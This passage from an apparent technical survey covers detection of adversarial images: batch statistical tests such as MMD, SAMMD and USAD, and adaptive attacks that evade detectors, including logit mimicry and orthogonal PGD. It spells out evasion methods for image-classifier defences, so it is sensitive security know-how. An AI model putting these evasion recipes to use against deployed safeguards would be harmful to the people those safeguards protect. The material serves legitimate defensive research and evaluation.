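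Ma and Ye's own results show how much this omission can hide. With the setting adjusted for the Carlini-Wagner attack, AmI caught every image that had fooled the classifier. In the same run, it also flagged 4,948 of the 5,385 images (92%) on which the attack had failed and the classifier was still right.

### How many alarms are real

When attacks are rare, most alarms are false, even from a detector as good as Roth's. If one input in 10,000 is adversarial, a detector that catches 99% of adversarial inputs and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones raises 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones per million inputs, so about one alarm in 100 is true.

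In general, if a share p of inputs is adversarial, the share of alarms that are real is

p · TPR / ( p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR ),

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. When p is small, raising the true-positive rate from 99% to 100% changes almost nothing, while halving the false-positive rate nearly doubles the share of real alarms. Roth's best ImageNet result, 99.9% detection at 0.3% false positives, would make about one alarm in 31 real.

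How much a false alarm matters depends on how the system handles flagged images. If a person has to inspect each one, 9,999 false alarms per million inputs may be too many, but a false alarm may do no harm if the system only replaces the label with its best estimate of the correct one. When Roth and colleagues corrected labels this way on their best CIFAR-10 network, accuracy on clean images fell only from 96.2% to 96.0%. The base rate of perturbed images can also be much higher than one in 10,000 for a particular user, since an attacker may submit many in a row.

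If one input in 10,000 is an attack, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.01% for half of all alarms to be real. A rate that low is hard even to measure, because the 10,000 clean images in the CIFAR-10 test set would produce one false alarm on average.

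## Testing a batch of inputs for adversarial noise

A detector that examines one image at a time can easily miss a weak trace of an attack, because natural differences between images can hide it. The same trace may stand out clearly when averaged over fifty images, so batch tests compare a group of incoming images with a set of clean ones. The defender can also set the false-positive rate (the share of clean batches wrongly flagged) in advance.

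### Two-sample and permutation tests

The defender keeps a reference set X of n images known to be clean and collects m incoming images, the queries, in a batch Y. The defender then runs a two-sample test to check whether X and Y could come from the same distribution. The null hypothesis is that they do, in which case the batch is clean. The test computes a statistic T(X, Y), which tends to grow as the two sets become more different, and flags the batch if T is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

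How large is too large depends on the images and on the statistic, and usually no formula gives the answer. A permutation test finds the threshold from the data:

1. Compute T for the real X and Y.
2. Pool all n + m images, shuffle them, deal n into one pile and m into the other, and compute T for the two piles.
3. Repeat the shuffle R times, for example 100.
4. Count the shuffled values that are at least as large as the real one. If there are c of them, the p-value is (1 + c)/(R + 1). Flag the batch if the p-value is no larger than a chosen level α, usually 0.05.

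With 100 shuffles and α = 0.05, the test flags the batch if at most four shuffled values are at least as large as the real one. If the batch is clean, the real split is one more random split, so its value is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 101 values. The chance that it ranks in the top five is 5/101, just under 5%. This holds for any statistic, provided that the images are independent draws from one distribution. The choice of statistic affects the test's power, the probability that it flags a batch containing adversarial inputs.

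### Maximum mean discrepancy

Most batch tests for adversarial noise have used the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. Suppose a function assigns a number to every image, and we compare its average over clean images with its average over the queries. MMD is the largest difference that any function in a certain family of smooth functions can produce. A kernel k(x, y), which measures how similar two images are, defines the family and makes the maximum easy to compute:

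MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)].

Here x and x′ are independent clean images, and y and y′ are independent queries. The first two terms are the average similarities within each group, and the last is twice the average similarity between the groups. If the average similarity is 0.60 within each group and 0.55 between them, then MMD² = 0.60 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.10. In practice, the test estimates each expectation by averaging over pairs of images, excluding pairs of an image with itself.

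The usual kernel is the Gaussian, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / b²). With this kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so in principle enough images will reveal any difference. But the number needed can be very large, and it depends heavily on the bandwidth b. The similarities between different images are all close to 0 if b is very small, and all close to 1 if b is very large. In both cases the terms of MMD nearly cancel, even if the images contain adversarial noise.

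### Tests on raw pixels

In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) applied an MMD test with a Gaussian kernel directly to the inputs of several models. They argued that adversarial inputs must follow a different distribution from the training data, since otherwise the model would classify them correctly. This is a good reason to expect some difference, but a particular kernel may not detect it from a reasonable number of images.

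On MNIST digits, 50 images were enough to detect FGSM at ε = 0.275 in all 200 repetitions. The test needed 100 images to detect JSMA, an attack that makes large changes to a few pixels. Even 500 images were not enough to detect an attack on a decision tree that changed about one pixel per image. The test also worked on Android malware and medical data, often with batches of 50 or fewer. It accepted clean batches about 95% of the time, as it should at α = 0.05.

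An ε of 0.275 is about 70 colour levels out of 255, which is a lot of noise. Carlini and Wagner reproduced the detection of FGSM and JSMA with batches of 50, then tried their own minimal-perturbation attack, which was not designed to evade the test. The test could no longer distinguish 100 adversarial MNIST digits from clean ones. On CIFAR-10 it failed even with 10,000 adversarial images, one for every image in the test set.

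They attributed the failure to the use of raw pixel values. A Gaussian kernel on pixels depends only on the distances between images, and two different photographs are so far apart that a tiny perturbation hardly changes the distance between them. They also thought the setting was unrealistically easy for the defender, who knows that the batch is either entirely clean or entirely adversarial.

### SAMMD: a repaired test on network features

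Three years later, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, argued that MMD had failed because of how researchers used it. They confirmed that the pixel version fails on CIFAR-10, then made three changes to it to produce SAMMD (semantic-aware MMD).

The most important change was to compare images by the features that the classifier computes just before its final layer, where a small perturbation has a larger effect than in the pixels. SAMMD's kernel is

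k(x, y) = [ (1 − a) · s(x, y) + a ] · q(x, y),

where s is a Gaussian kernel on the features, q is a Gaussian kernel on the pixels, and a is a number between 0 and 1. The factor q is there to preserve the property that MMD is zero only for identical distributions.

SAMMD also tunes the kernel to the batch. For large samples, the test's power depends mainly on MMD² divided by the standard deviation of its estimate. SAMMD therefore splits the images in two, adjusts the parameter a and the bandwidths on one part to maximise this ratio, and runs the test on the other. The test had less power in an experiment that left the bandwidth fixed. However, tuning leaves fewer images for testing, which is a bigger problem when the batch is small.

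The last change deals with images that are not independent. An attacker may send several perturbed versions of one photograph, for example, and Gao and colleagues measured stronger dependence within such sets than within clean data. Ordinary shuffling then gives the wrong threshold, and the false-positive rate can exceed α. SAMMD instead uses the wild bootstrap, which keeps the images in order and multiplies the terms of the statistic by random weights that are similar for neighbouring images. The simulated values then vary about as much as the statistic would on dependent data.

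For each of six attacks on batches of 500 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, SAMMD had the highest power of the tests compared. Gao and colleagues also tried using two single-input signals, local intrinsic dimensionality and Mahalanobis distance, in an MMD test. Both versions flagged clean batches far more than 5% of the time, which made them useless as tests.

They then ran an adaptive attack that raised the classifier's loss while lowering the test statistic. The test still detected the images, and only 61% of them fooled the classifier, compared with 100% for ordinary PGD. But the real test tunes its kernel after the queries arrive, so the attack targeted a version with fixed settings. An attacker could run that tuning on the images before sending them, so this result is weaker evidence of security than it appears.

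### USAD: spread and sensitivity to noise

Waiting for a batch of 500 inputs is slow if the aim is to stop an attack early. In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) found that an MMD test on features caught 91% of adversarial batches of 100 images, 78% of batches of 50 and 59% of batches of 20. They attribute this to MMD being most sensitive to a shift in the average position of the features, while adversarial images often differ more in how widely their features are scattered. Their own test, Uncertainty-aware Statistical Adversarial Detection (USAD), combines two statistics designed to detect other kinds of difference.

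The first is the variance discrepancy, VD. Let f(x) be the features of an image and ℓ a kernel on features. The spread of the clean distribution P is

V_P = E[ℓ(f(x), f(x))] − E[ℓ(f(x), f(x′))],

and the spread V_Q of the query distribution is defined in the same way. With a Gaussian kernel every image has a similarity of 1 to itself, so the spread is simply 1 minus the average similarity between two different images. The statistic is

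VD = (V_P − V_Q)².

If the average similarity is 0.60 among clean images and 0.45 among queries, the spreads are 0.40 and 0.55, and VD is the square of their difference, 0.0225. Squaring makes VD respond the same way whether an attack scatters the features or bunches them together. Unlike MMD, VD doesn't compare clean images with queries, so it stays at zero if the features all move as a group without changing their spread.

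The perturbation-based covariance discrepancy, PCD, measures how the features of each image respond to random noise. The test makes K = 200 copies of an image x, adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1/255 to each, and computes the covariance matrix of the resulting features:

Σ_x = (1/(K − 1)) Σ_k ( f(x + η_k) − f̄ )( f(x + η_k) − f̄ )ᵀ,

where η_k is the noise in copy k and f̄ is the average of the features over the copies. Large entries on the diagonal mean that a feature is unstable under noise. PCD is then the MMD² formula again, applied to these matrices instead of to the images. It is related to the single-input test of Roth and colleagues, which looks at how noise shifts the class scores.

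Zhou and colleagues expect adversarial images to be unstable because they lie near decision boundaries. That premise is open to doubt because Roth and colleagues found adversarial images slightly farther from the boundary than clean ones. PCD doesn't depend on the premise, since it detects any difference in the response to noise, in either direction.

To combine the two numbers into v = (VD, PCD), USAD repeatedly draws two separate groups of clean images and records how much VD and PCD vary by chance and how far they vary together. These values form a 2 × 2 matrix S, and the final statistic is

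T = vᵀ S⁻¹ v.

A VD value typical of two clean groups therefore counts for little, and if VD and PCD tend to rise together on clean data, the formula avoids counting the same evidence twice. An ordinary permutation test then sets the threshold. This test assumes that the images are independent, an assumption SAMMD was designed to avoid. Consecutive video frames, for example, would violate it.

### Power at 4/255, with and without an adaptive attack

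The table shows the power of these tests on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 4/255 and α = 0.05, when every image in the batch is adversarial. It includes MMD-DUAL, a recent test that combines several kernels and is harder to beat than SAMMD. In each adaptive row, the attacker runs a version of PGD that raises the classifier's loss and lowers the statistic named in that row.

| Test | Attack | 10 images | 20 images | 30 images | 50 images |
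|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | PGD | 0.292 | 0.486 | 0.650 | 0.832 |
| MMD-DUAL | PGD | 0.752 | 0.978 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| PCD | PGD | 0.486 | 0.828 | 0.958 | 1.000 |
| VD | PGD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| USAD | PGD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| PCD | adaptive | 0.388 | 0.714 | 0.768 | 0.914 |
| VD | adaptive | 0.186 | 0.326 | 0.416 | 0.614 |
| USAD | adaptive | 0.818 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

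Against ordinary PGD, VD alone detects every batch of ten, so adding PCD doesn't improve detection. Combining the two in USAD helps against the adaptive attack, where VD alone falls to 0.186 with ten images and USAD still reaches 0.818.

That 0.818 is probably too optimistic. The attack took only five steps, while Mądry and colleagues used twenty in their hardest test, even though their classifier had no detector to evade. The attack also subtracted the statistic from the loss without a weight to balance fooling the classifier against evading the detector. The rows for VD and USAD also come from different attacks, and lowering two statistics in five steps is harder than lowering one.

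A second experiment by Zhou and colleagues supports this reading. They adapted the Carlini-Wagner attack to USAD and ran it for 200 steps. The test then detected 44.8% of batches of 50, although every image in them was adversarial. The perturbations had an average ℓ2 length of only 0.072, compared with 0.87 for a perturbation of 4/255 in every entry. The drop may therefore come as much from the smaller perturbations as from the extra steps, but a real attacker can choose both the perturbation size and the number of steps.

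Power also falls as the budget shrinks when the attacker ignores the test. At a budget of 1/255, with batches of 50 CIFAR-10 images that had all fooled the classifier, USAD's power was 0.810 for FGSM, 0.663 for PGD and 0.298 for AutoAttack. Power also depended on the network. On ImageNet at 1/255, it ranged from 0.135 to 0.748 for a convolutional network but was 1.000 on all five attacks for a vision transformer.

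When the attacker computed the noise on a different network, USAD detected every batch of 50 at 4/255 for each of three other architectures. In the same test, SAMMD's power against AutoAttack dropped from 0.995 to less than 0.4, which suggests that the shift it relies on is partly specific to the attacked network.

### Batches that are mostly clean

An attacker can easily weaken the test by mixing clean images into a batch. The next table gives the share of batches flagged when PGD images at 4/255 make up only part of a batch of 50. The last row has no adversarial images, so its figures are false-positive rates.

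| Share of clean images | SAMMD | PCD | VD | USAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.828 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 40% | 0.344 | 0.356 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 60% | 0.196 | 0.142 | 0.998 | 0.900 |
| 80% | 0.052 | 0.066 | 0.778 | 0.350 |
| 100% | 0.040 | 0.056 | 0.060 | 0.038 |

When ten of the 50 images in a batch are adversarial, VD alone detects 77.8% of batches and USAD only 35.0%. PCD's detection rate is close to its false-positive rate here, so including it in USAD adds random variation and almost no evidence. USAD's weights cannot correct for this because they are based on how much each statistic fluctuates on clean data, not on which statistic the current attack affects. USAD therefore protects better than VD alone against an attack aimed at VD, but it is less likely to detect an attack when only some of the images in the batch are adversarial.

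Larger batches help, but slowly. If a share p of the queries is adversarial, the difference between the two distributions shrinks roughly in proportion to p, while the sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of images. Halving p therefore requires about four times as many images for the same power. The number that counts is the effective sample size,

N = nm / (n + m),

which can never exceed the size n of the reference set. With 100 reference images, going from 50 queries to 1,000 raises N only from 33 to 91, so the defender has to enlarge the reference set as well.

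Zhou and colleagues tested this with 100 reference images and PGD at 8/255, double the earlier budget. With 10% of the queries adversarial, USAD's power rose from 0.650 for batches of 50 to 0.961 for batches of 1,000. With 5%, it reached only 0.396 for batches of 1,000. With 1%, it was 0.067, barely above the false-positive rate of 0.05, and the MMD tests did no better.

Batch tests therefore work poorly against rare, scattered attacks. If one input in 10,000 is adversarial and a defender tests a million inputs in batches of 50, about 100 of the 20,000 batches will contain an adversarial image, nearly always just one. In the experiment at 8/255, USAD flagged 5.0% of batches with one adversarial image, which is no higher than its false-alarm rate. The defender would get about 1,000 alarms, of which perhaps five would come from a batch with an adversarial image, the same as if the batches had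 been picked at random.

The guarantee on false alarms also protects clean images no better than a single-input detector at the same setting. At α = 0.05, the 1,000 flagged batches contain 50,000 images, nearly all of them clean, so a clean image has a 5% chance of being held up with either method. The defender can choose a smaller α, but this lowers the power, and a level of 0.001 needs at least 999 shuffles per test. The published power figures for USAD all use 0.05.

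The method suits concentrated attacks, such as one user sending many perturbed images in a row. Gao and colleagues suggest using it to check a newly acquired dataset for adversarial images before training on it. In that case, the batch can be large and the results aren't needed immediately.

### Harmless changes in the data

A permutation test controls the false-positive rate only when clean queries follow the same distribution as the reference set. A positive result is evidence that the distributions differ, which can happen without an attack. On MNIST, Grosse and colleagues measured an MMD of 0.105 for unaltered digits, 0.603 for FGSM at ε = 0.275, and 1.021 for digits that were only blurred. New lighting or a different camera could have a similar effect. So could a user who photographs only cats, since a batch from one class would probably have less varied features than a reference set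 with all ten classes.

Zhou and colleagues tested how much a mild change in the clean images matters by using CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test images for the same ten classes. VD flagged 9.75% of the clean batches and PCD 7.77%, when both should have flagged 5%. Both still detected every PGD batch at 4/255. When the thresholds were raised until only 1% of CIFAR-10.1 batches were flagged, VD caught 99.93% of the PGD batches and PCD 99.57%.

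A defender who knows what harmless changes to expect can thus allow for them with little loss of detection power, at least when every image in the attacked batch is adversarial. This was an easy case, however, because CIFAR-10.1 closely imitates CIFAR-10. A higher threshold would reduce detection power more against diluted or adaptive attacks, which already produce weak signals.

### Finding the adversarial inputs in a flagged batch

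When the test flags a batch, the defender knows that something is wrong with it, but not which images are responsible. Grosse and colleagues acknowledged this as the approach's main limitation, since nobody can estimate a distribution from a single example.

Both of USAD's statistics are sums with a separate term for each image, so Zhou and colleagues suggest ranking the images by how much they contribute. For VD, if the batch is more spread out than the reference set, the images least similar to the rest of the batch rank highest. A clean but unusual photograph could therefore rank high too, and the guarantee on false alarms does not cover the ranking.

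They also suggest running a single-input detector only on flagged batches. This would help when attacks are rare, because adversarial images should be much more common in those batches than in the whole stream. If 20% of the images in a flagged batch are adversarial, about 96% of the alarms from a detector with a true-positive rate of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1% would be correct, compared with 1% when one input in 10,000 is adversarial. But the single-input detector also has to withstand the attack. Zhou and colleagues tested a recent one, PFD, against the same 200-step attack, this time aimed at PFD, and PFD flagged none of the adversarial images.

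## What happens when the attack targets the detector too

Like PFD, many other detectors have failed once the attacker took them into account. A fair test therefore uses an adaptive attack and assumes that the attacker knows how the detector works. Under this assumption, known in security as Kerckhoffs's principle, the defender can keep a key secret but not the design, which matters for some recent detectors.

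### The combined objective

Let f be the classifier, g(x′) the detector's suspicion score and φ the threshold above which the detector flags an input. An attacker who wants the wrong label t needs an x′ that meets three conditions:

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, f(x′) = t, g(x′) ≤ φ.

The budget is easy to enforce, because PGD returns to it after every step. The other two conditions have no such shortcut, so attackers usually fold them into one loss:

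minimise L(x′, t) + λ · g(x′), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

L(x′, t) is the classifier's loss for the label t, which is small when the classifier gives t a high score, and λ sets the detector's weight. The attacker runs PGD on the sum. This works on any detector whose score has useful gradients. An attack counts as successful only if the image gets the wrong label and passes the detector, so a success rate means little without the false-positive rate that φ produces on clean images.

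### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner established this kind of test in their 2017 study of ten detectors from seven papers. They tested each detector against an oblivious attacker, a white-box attacker who had the detector's parameters, and a black-box attacker who knew only how the defender had trained the detector.

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had believed, even against the oblivious attacker. A detector by Jan Hendrik Metzen and others, a second network attached to the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of FGSM images. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, it caught 81%, with a false-positive rate of 28%. Kernel density failed on CIFAR-10 because, in 80% of cases, the adversarial image looked more typical of its new class than the original image did of its own.

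For the white-box attack on detectors that are themselves networks, they turned the detector into an extra class. If the classifier has N classes with scores Z(x)ᵢ, and the detector's output D(x) is positive for suspicious images, the extra class gets the score

(D(x) + 1) · max over i of Z(x)ᵢ.

Suppose the highest ordinary score is 10. If D(x) = 0.2, the extra class scores 12, so the combined model labels the image "adversarial". If D(x) = −0.2, the extra class scores 8, and the model keeps the ordinary label. An attacker can now run the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack on the combined model, because any image the model assigns to class t has fooled the classifier and passed the detector.

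The table shows how much larger, on average, the perturbation had to be in ℓ2 norm than on an undefended network. The figures come from the May 2017 preprint.

| Detector | Method | Extra distortion, MNIST | Extra distortion, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metzen | second network on inner layers | not tested | 34% |
| Gong | second network on the image | 11% | 24% |
| Grosse | extra "adversarial" class | 10% | 8% |
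| Hendrycks and Gimpel | trailing principal components of the image | 0% | 0% |
| Bhagoji | classifier limited to leading components | 0% | 0% |
| Li | principal components of inner layers | 0% | 0% |
| Grosse | MMD test on batches | 0% | 0% |
| Feinman | kernel density | 85% | 0% |
| Feinman | random dropout | 85% | 95% |
| Li | blurring | 0% | 0% |

The version published in November gives different CIFAR-10 figures for three detectors. The figure is under 5% for Gong's detector and for Grosse's extra class, and about five times the original distortion for dropout. In both versions, the altered CIFAR-10 images still looked like the originals. Perturbations came close to visible only on MNIST, for kernel density and dropout.

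These figures probably overstate the attacker's difficulty. Carlini and Wagner kept perturbing each image until the detector did no better than chance, even if the defender was willing to flag half of all clean images. Against a defender who tolerates only 1% false positives, the attacker could stop much earlier.

The zeros for principal components show that an attack can leave a trace that isn't necessary for it to work. Ordinary perturbations on MNIST disturb the trailing components, which Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector checks. Carlini and Wagner found perturbations that changed only the leading components, and the detector missed them.

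Feinman's dropout detector was the hardest to beat. It runs the image through the network 30 times with random neurons switched off and flags it if the outputs vary too much. Carlini and Wagner first used the extra-class method, but the detector still caught 60% of the images. The method failed because the detector computes its score from probabilities, which can differ by several orders of magnitude, so no single constant c balanced the terms of the loss. They then drew several fixed copies of the network, each with different neurons switched off, and looked for one perturbation that made every copy give the same wrong label, so that the outputs would hardly vary. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

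Withholding a detector's parameters from attackers added little to its protection. Black-box attacks on Grosse's extra-class detector needed perturbations more than twice as long as white-box attacks did, but the detector accounted for little of the difference. On MNIST, perturbations transferred from one undefended network to another 98% of the time at an average length of 5.1. With the detector in place, the success rate was the same and the average length rose to 5.3. An attacker with only 5% of the training data could defeat the kernel density detector with no more distortion than a white-box attacker needed.

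The study covers small images and detectors from a single year, and it can't rule out a better detector. Its method may be its more lasting contribution, since it showed that a detection rate is weak evidence of security when it was measured without an attack on the detector.

### Roth's test and its successors

Roth and colleagues published their noise test two years later. It flags an image if adding random noise pushes the class scores back towards another label. They expected an attacker who knew about the test to look for perturbations that still work when noise is added.

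In *Are Odds Really Odd?*, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) first improved the test by replacing its thresholds with a small neural network that receives the image's logits and the average logits of its noisy copies. The network can detect any abnormal pattern in the logits, not only a drift towards the true class. With very faint noise, it caught 97.8% of ordinary adversarial images at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 38.2% for the original test.

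They then attacked both versions with what they call logit mimicry. For each class t, the attacker averages the logits of clean images that the classifier labels t, once without noise (h_t) and once with it (h′_t). The attack looks for a perturbed image whose own logits match these profiles, by minimising

α ‖Z(x′) − h_t‖ + (1 − α) ‖Z(x′ + η) − h′_t‖,

where η is random noise and α is 0.25. An image that matches both profiles has the label t and also responds to noise as a clean member of class t would. The attacker needs the classifier and some clean images, but not the detector's parameters.

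The table gives detection rates on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, for one of the noise strengths tested. Every attack fooled the classifier more than 99% of the time.

| Detector | Attack | Flagged at 1% false positives | Flagged at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roth's test | ordinary | 96.6% | 99.9% |
| Roth's test | perturbation that withstands noise | 3.6% | 48.8% |
| Roth's test | mimicry | 0.3% | 2.2% |
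| Learned detector | ordinary | 99.9% | 100% |
| Learned detector | perturbation that withstands noise | 74.9% | 93.5% |
| Learned detector | mimicry | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| Retrained on mimicry | mimicry | 26.6% | 62.7% |
| Retrained on mimicry | mimicry plus detector loss | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| After 25 rounds of retraining | mimicry | 49.4% | 83.1% |
| After 25 rounds of retraining | mimicry plus detector loss | 0.6% | 2.9% |

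Under mimicry, both detectors flagged adversarial images less often than clean ones. Roth and colleagues' informed attack was much weaker, especially against the learned detector, so a defender who tried only that attack would have thought the detector fairly safe.

Retraining the detector on mimicry images raised detection to 62.7%, but detection fell to 1.7% once the attacker added the new detector's loss to the objective. Hosseini and colleagues then alternated attack and retraining for 25 rounds, using 1,000 new adversarial images and 1,000 clean ones each time. The final detector caught 83.1% of the old mimicry images, but only 2.9% of those from a new attack that targeted it. Retraining had improved detection of the attacks used in earlier rounds, but the attacker could still find new perturbations that the detector missed.

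Hosseini and colleagues conclude that logit statistics cannot reveal adversarial examples at all. Their experiment is too narrow to support that conclusion, since it used one classifier, one dataset and a small detector trained on few images. But the 25 rounds do undermine the common suggestion that a defender can fix a broken detector by training it on the attack that broke it.

### Why adding the two losses can understate an attack

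The attacker needs to fool both the classifier and the detector, but minimizing the sum L + λg lets progress on one make up for failure on the other. If λ is too large, the attack may push the detector's score far below the threshold while the label stays correct. If λ is too small, the classifier becomes extremely confident in the wrong label, but the detector still flags the image. In both cases the attack uses up its budget on a goal it has already reached. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) calls this "perturbation waste".

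Tuning λ helps, but the right value differs between images and can change during a single attack, so there may be no constant that works throughout. A defender who tests only attacks that use one badly chosen λ will see many of them fail and may mistakenly attribute the failures to the detector.

Bryniarski and colleagues removed λ. Each step of their selective attack lowers the classifier's loss if the image doesn't yet have the label t, and otherwise lowers the detector's score.

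This can still go in circles if the two gradients point in nearly opposite directions, because each step then undoes the last. Their orthogonal attack therefore removes from each step the part that would affect the other goal. When the label still needs to change, the attacker steps against

∇L − ( ∇L·∇g / ‖∇g‖² ) ∇g,

which is at right angles to ∇g. When the detector still needs fooling, L and g swap places.

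For example, an image with two pixels might have ∇L = (2, 1) and ∇g = (−3, 0). With λ = 1 the sum is (−1, 1), so the attacker moves along (1, −1). A small step in that direction lowers the detector's score by 3 units but raises the classifier's loss by 1, so the image moves away from the wrong label. The orthogonal formula gives (0, 1), so the attacker moves along (0, −1), which lowers the classifier's loss by 1 and leaves the detector's score unchanged.

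They tested both attacks on a "honeypot" defence, whose designers had trained the classifier to contain deliberate weak spots. Ordinary attacks tend to find these weak spots, and the detector recognises the resulting pattern of neuron activity. The designers had reported that only 2% of attacks succeeded at a false-positive rate of 5%. At the same perturbation budget on CIFAR-10, the selective attack succeeded 99.8% of the time and the orthogonal attack every time. Even when the defender flagged half of all clean images, the orthogonal attack succeeded 93% of the time and the selective attack 50.5%.

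The jump from 2% to nearly 100% mostly shows how weak the original evaluation was, not how much orthogonal steps help, since the selective attack got almost as far without them. Orthogonal steps made a difference against the stricter threshold, where fewer perturbations could fool both the classifier and the detector.

Bryniarski and colleagues also defeated three other published detectors, including one based on steganalysis. In all four cases, they reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% and the detector's AUROC to below 50%. The CIFAR-10 attacks took a few minutes on a single graphics processor.

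### Claims of survival from 2026

*Learning to Verify* (2026) gives a useful standard for judging newer results. Under this standard, a credible evaluation attacks each detector directly, checks that the perturbations stay within the budget, and reports how often the attack succeeded, so that readers don't credit a detector for withstanding a weak attack.

Two of the recent detectors meet much of this standard. Zhou and colleagues gave their attacker full access to the classifier and to USAD. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also allowed full access in their tests of GraphRectify, and they report that the attacks cut the classifier's accuracy to 9%. It is unclear whether the attacks were also strong enough to test the detector.

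There is some reason to doubt that the attack fully tested the detector. Vashagh and Razavi-Far gave the classifier's loss and the detector's loss equal, fixed weights in every experiment. Once the classifier gets the label wrong, its loss can keep growing without limit, while the detector's loss cannot fall below zero. The attack can therefore keep gaining by making the classifier more confident in its mistake, which is the perturbation waste that Bryniarski and colleagues described.

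The results fit this explanation. GraphRectify's AUROC was 83.6% against the one-step attack, 87.4% against 20 steps of PGD and 91.2% against a 100-step attack. More steps should make evasion easier, because any image the one-step attack can reach is also within the longer attack's budget. But the one-step score may be lower because the detector was trained on PGD images, which may differ from one-step images, or because some one-step images didn't fool the classifier. The pattern is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the detector would fail. Running the selective or orthogonal attack would test this directly.

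### Detectors that rely on a secret

Another approach is to give the detector a key that is kept secret from the attacker. Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, report that their detector caught 84% to 90% of images from an attacker who knew its whole design but not its key, compared with about 98% for ordinary attacks. The 84% to 90% figure appears to be overall accuracy on clean and adversarial images, as the 98% figure is, so the errors may include many false alarms.

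The detector compares two versions of each image.

1. It computes the classifier's features for the image.
2. It also makes a rounded copy. It scales each pixel value to a whole number and replaces it with a neighbouring prime, and a secret bit for that pixel decides whether to round down or up. For example, a pixel value of 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, so the rounded value is 0.37 or 0.41.
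3. It looks up the nearest reference images for each version and compares the two neighbourhoods using the Gromov-Wasserstein distance. This distance compares the spacing of points *within* each group, so the groups can lie in entirely different spaces.
4. A standard classifier decides from six such measurements whether the image is adversarial.

The idea is that a small perturbation moves the features far towards the wrong class but barely moves the rounded copy, so the two neighbourhoods differ.

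A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the key has 3,072 bits, far too many to guess. The adaptive attacker instead draws many random keys and looks for a perturbation that works on average:

maximise L(x′, y) − λ · E_b[ C(x′, x; b) ],

where L(x′, y) is the loss for the correct label y, b is a random key and C measures how far the perturbed image's features and rounded copy have moved from those of the original.

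Kaul and colleagues have a reasonable case for withholding the key. Kerckhoffs's principle permits a public design with a private key, which is how encryption works. A company can keep a few thousand bits secret on its own server more easily than it can hide how a published detector works. There is also evidence that hidden randomness can make attacks harder. Dropout was the most robust of the ten detectors from 2017, and Carlini and Wagner counted it as a success that a white-box attack on it was nearly as hard as a black-box one.

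But a key protects a detector only if a perturbation computed with other keys fails against the real key. Here a wrong key produces almost the same picture as the right one, whereas in encryption it produces gibberish. If pixel values are scaled to 10,000, one of the settings that Kaul and colleagues discuss, consecutive primes are never more than 36 apart. The choice between rounding down and up therefore changes a pixel by at most 0.0036 of the full range, which is less than one colour level out of 255. Different photographs are much farther apart than that, so the rounded copy should have nearly the same neighbours whatever the key.

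If the key matters so little, something else probably explains the 84% to 90%, and the attack itself is a likely candidate. It never uses the detector's score. It penalises any change in the image's features, but the classifier reads the label from those features, so they have to change for the label to change. The attacker's two goals therefore conflict more than they need to. A real attacker could let the features change as much as the new label requires and adjust only the six measurements that the detector uses. An attacker also needs a smooth substitute for rounding, because its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and Kaul and colleagues don't mention one when they describe their attack.

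The word "provable" in the title refers to theorems about the distance between the two neighbourhoods. One guarantees a large distance for an adversarial image if there is a wide enough gap between its nearer and farther neighbours in feature space. If the gap is too small, the guaranteed distance is zero. An attacker can look for a perturbation with a small gap, so the theorem doesn't rule out an attack that evades the detector. A further result predicts that the separation grows with the size of the perturbation, but it assumes that features respond in a typical way, which an adaptive attacker would try to avoid. Kaul and colleagues describe the guarantees as local and dependent on explicit assumptions.

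In both of their adaptive attacks, the attacker doesn't know the key. Repeating the attacks with the key known and the detector's score included in the objective would distinguish between the two explanations. If detection stayed near 90%, the detector would be strong even without a secret key. If detection fell sharply, security would depend entirely on the key, and the defender would have to make sure an attacker couldn't work around it by submitting many images and watching which ones the system rejects.

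Work on a related problem suggests that keeping a detector secret may protect it less than defenders expect. In *Fragile Reconstruction*, Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026) attacked three detectors of AI-generated images, all of which measure how well a generative model can reproduce a picture. With full knowledge of the detector and a budget of 8/255, the attacks reduced accuracy to nearly 0%. The researchers then computed perturbations on one detector and tried them on another that used a different method, across all pairings of training data. Average accuracy was between 49% and 52%, where guessing gives 50%. These detectors detect traces of an image generator, not adversarial noise, and all three rely on the same kind of signal, which probably helped the perturbations transfer. A detector with a more unusual signal might be harder to attack without knowing how it works. But the attacker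 in this experiment knew neither the method nor the training data of the target detector, which is much less than Kaul's attacker knew.

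## How adversarial training changes what attacks achieve

Adversarial training changes the classifier by training it on perturbed images with their correct labels, so that fewer perturbations work, whereas a detector tries to catch the inputs that fool an unchanged classifier. On CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255, adversarial training has raised robust accuracy from zero to about 74%.

### The min-max objective

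Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low average loss on clean images. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low average loss after an attacker has done the worst possible to each image:

minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ].

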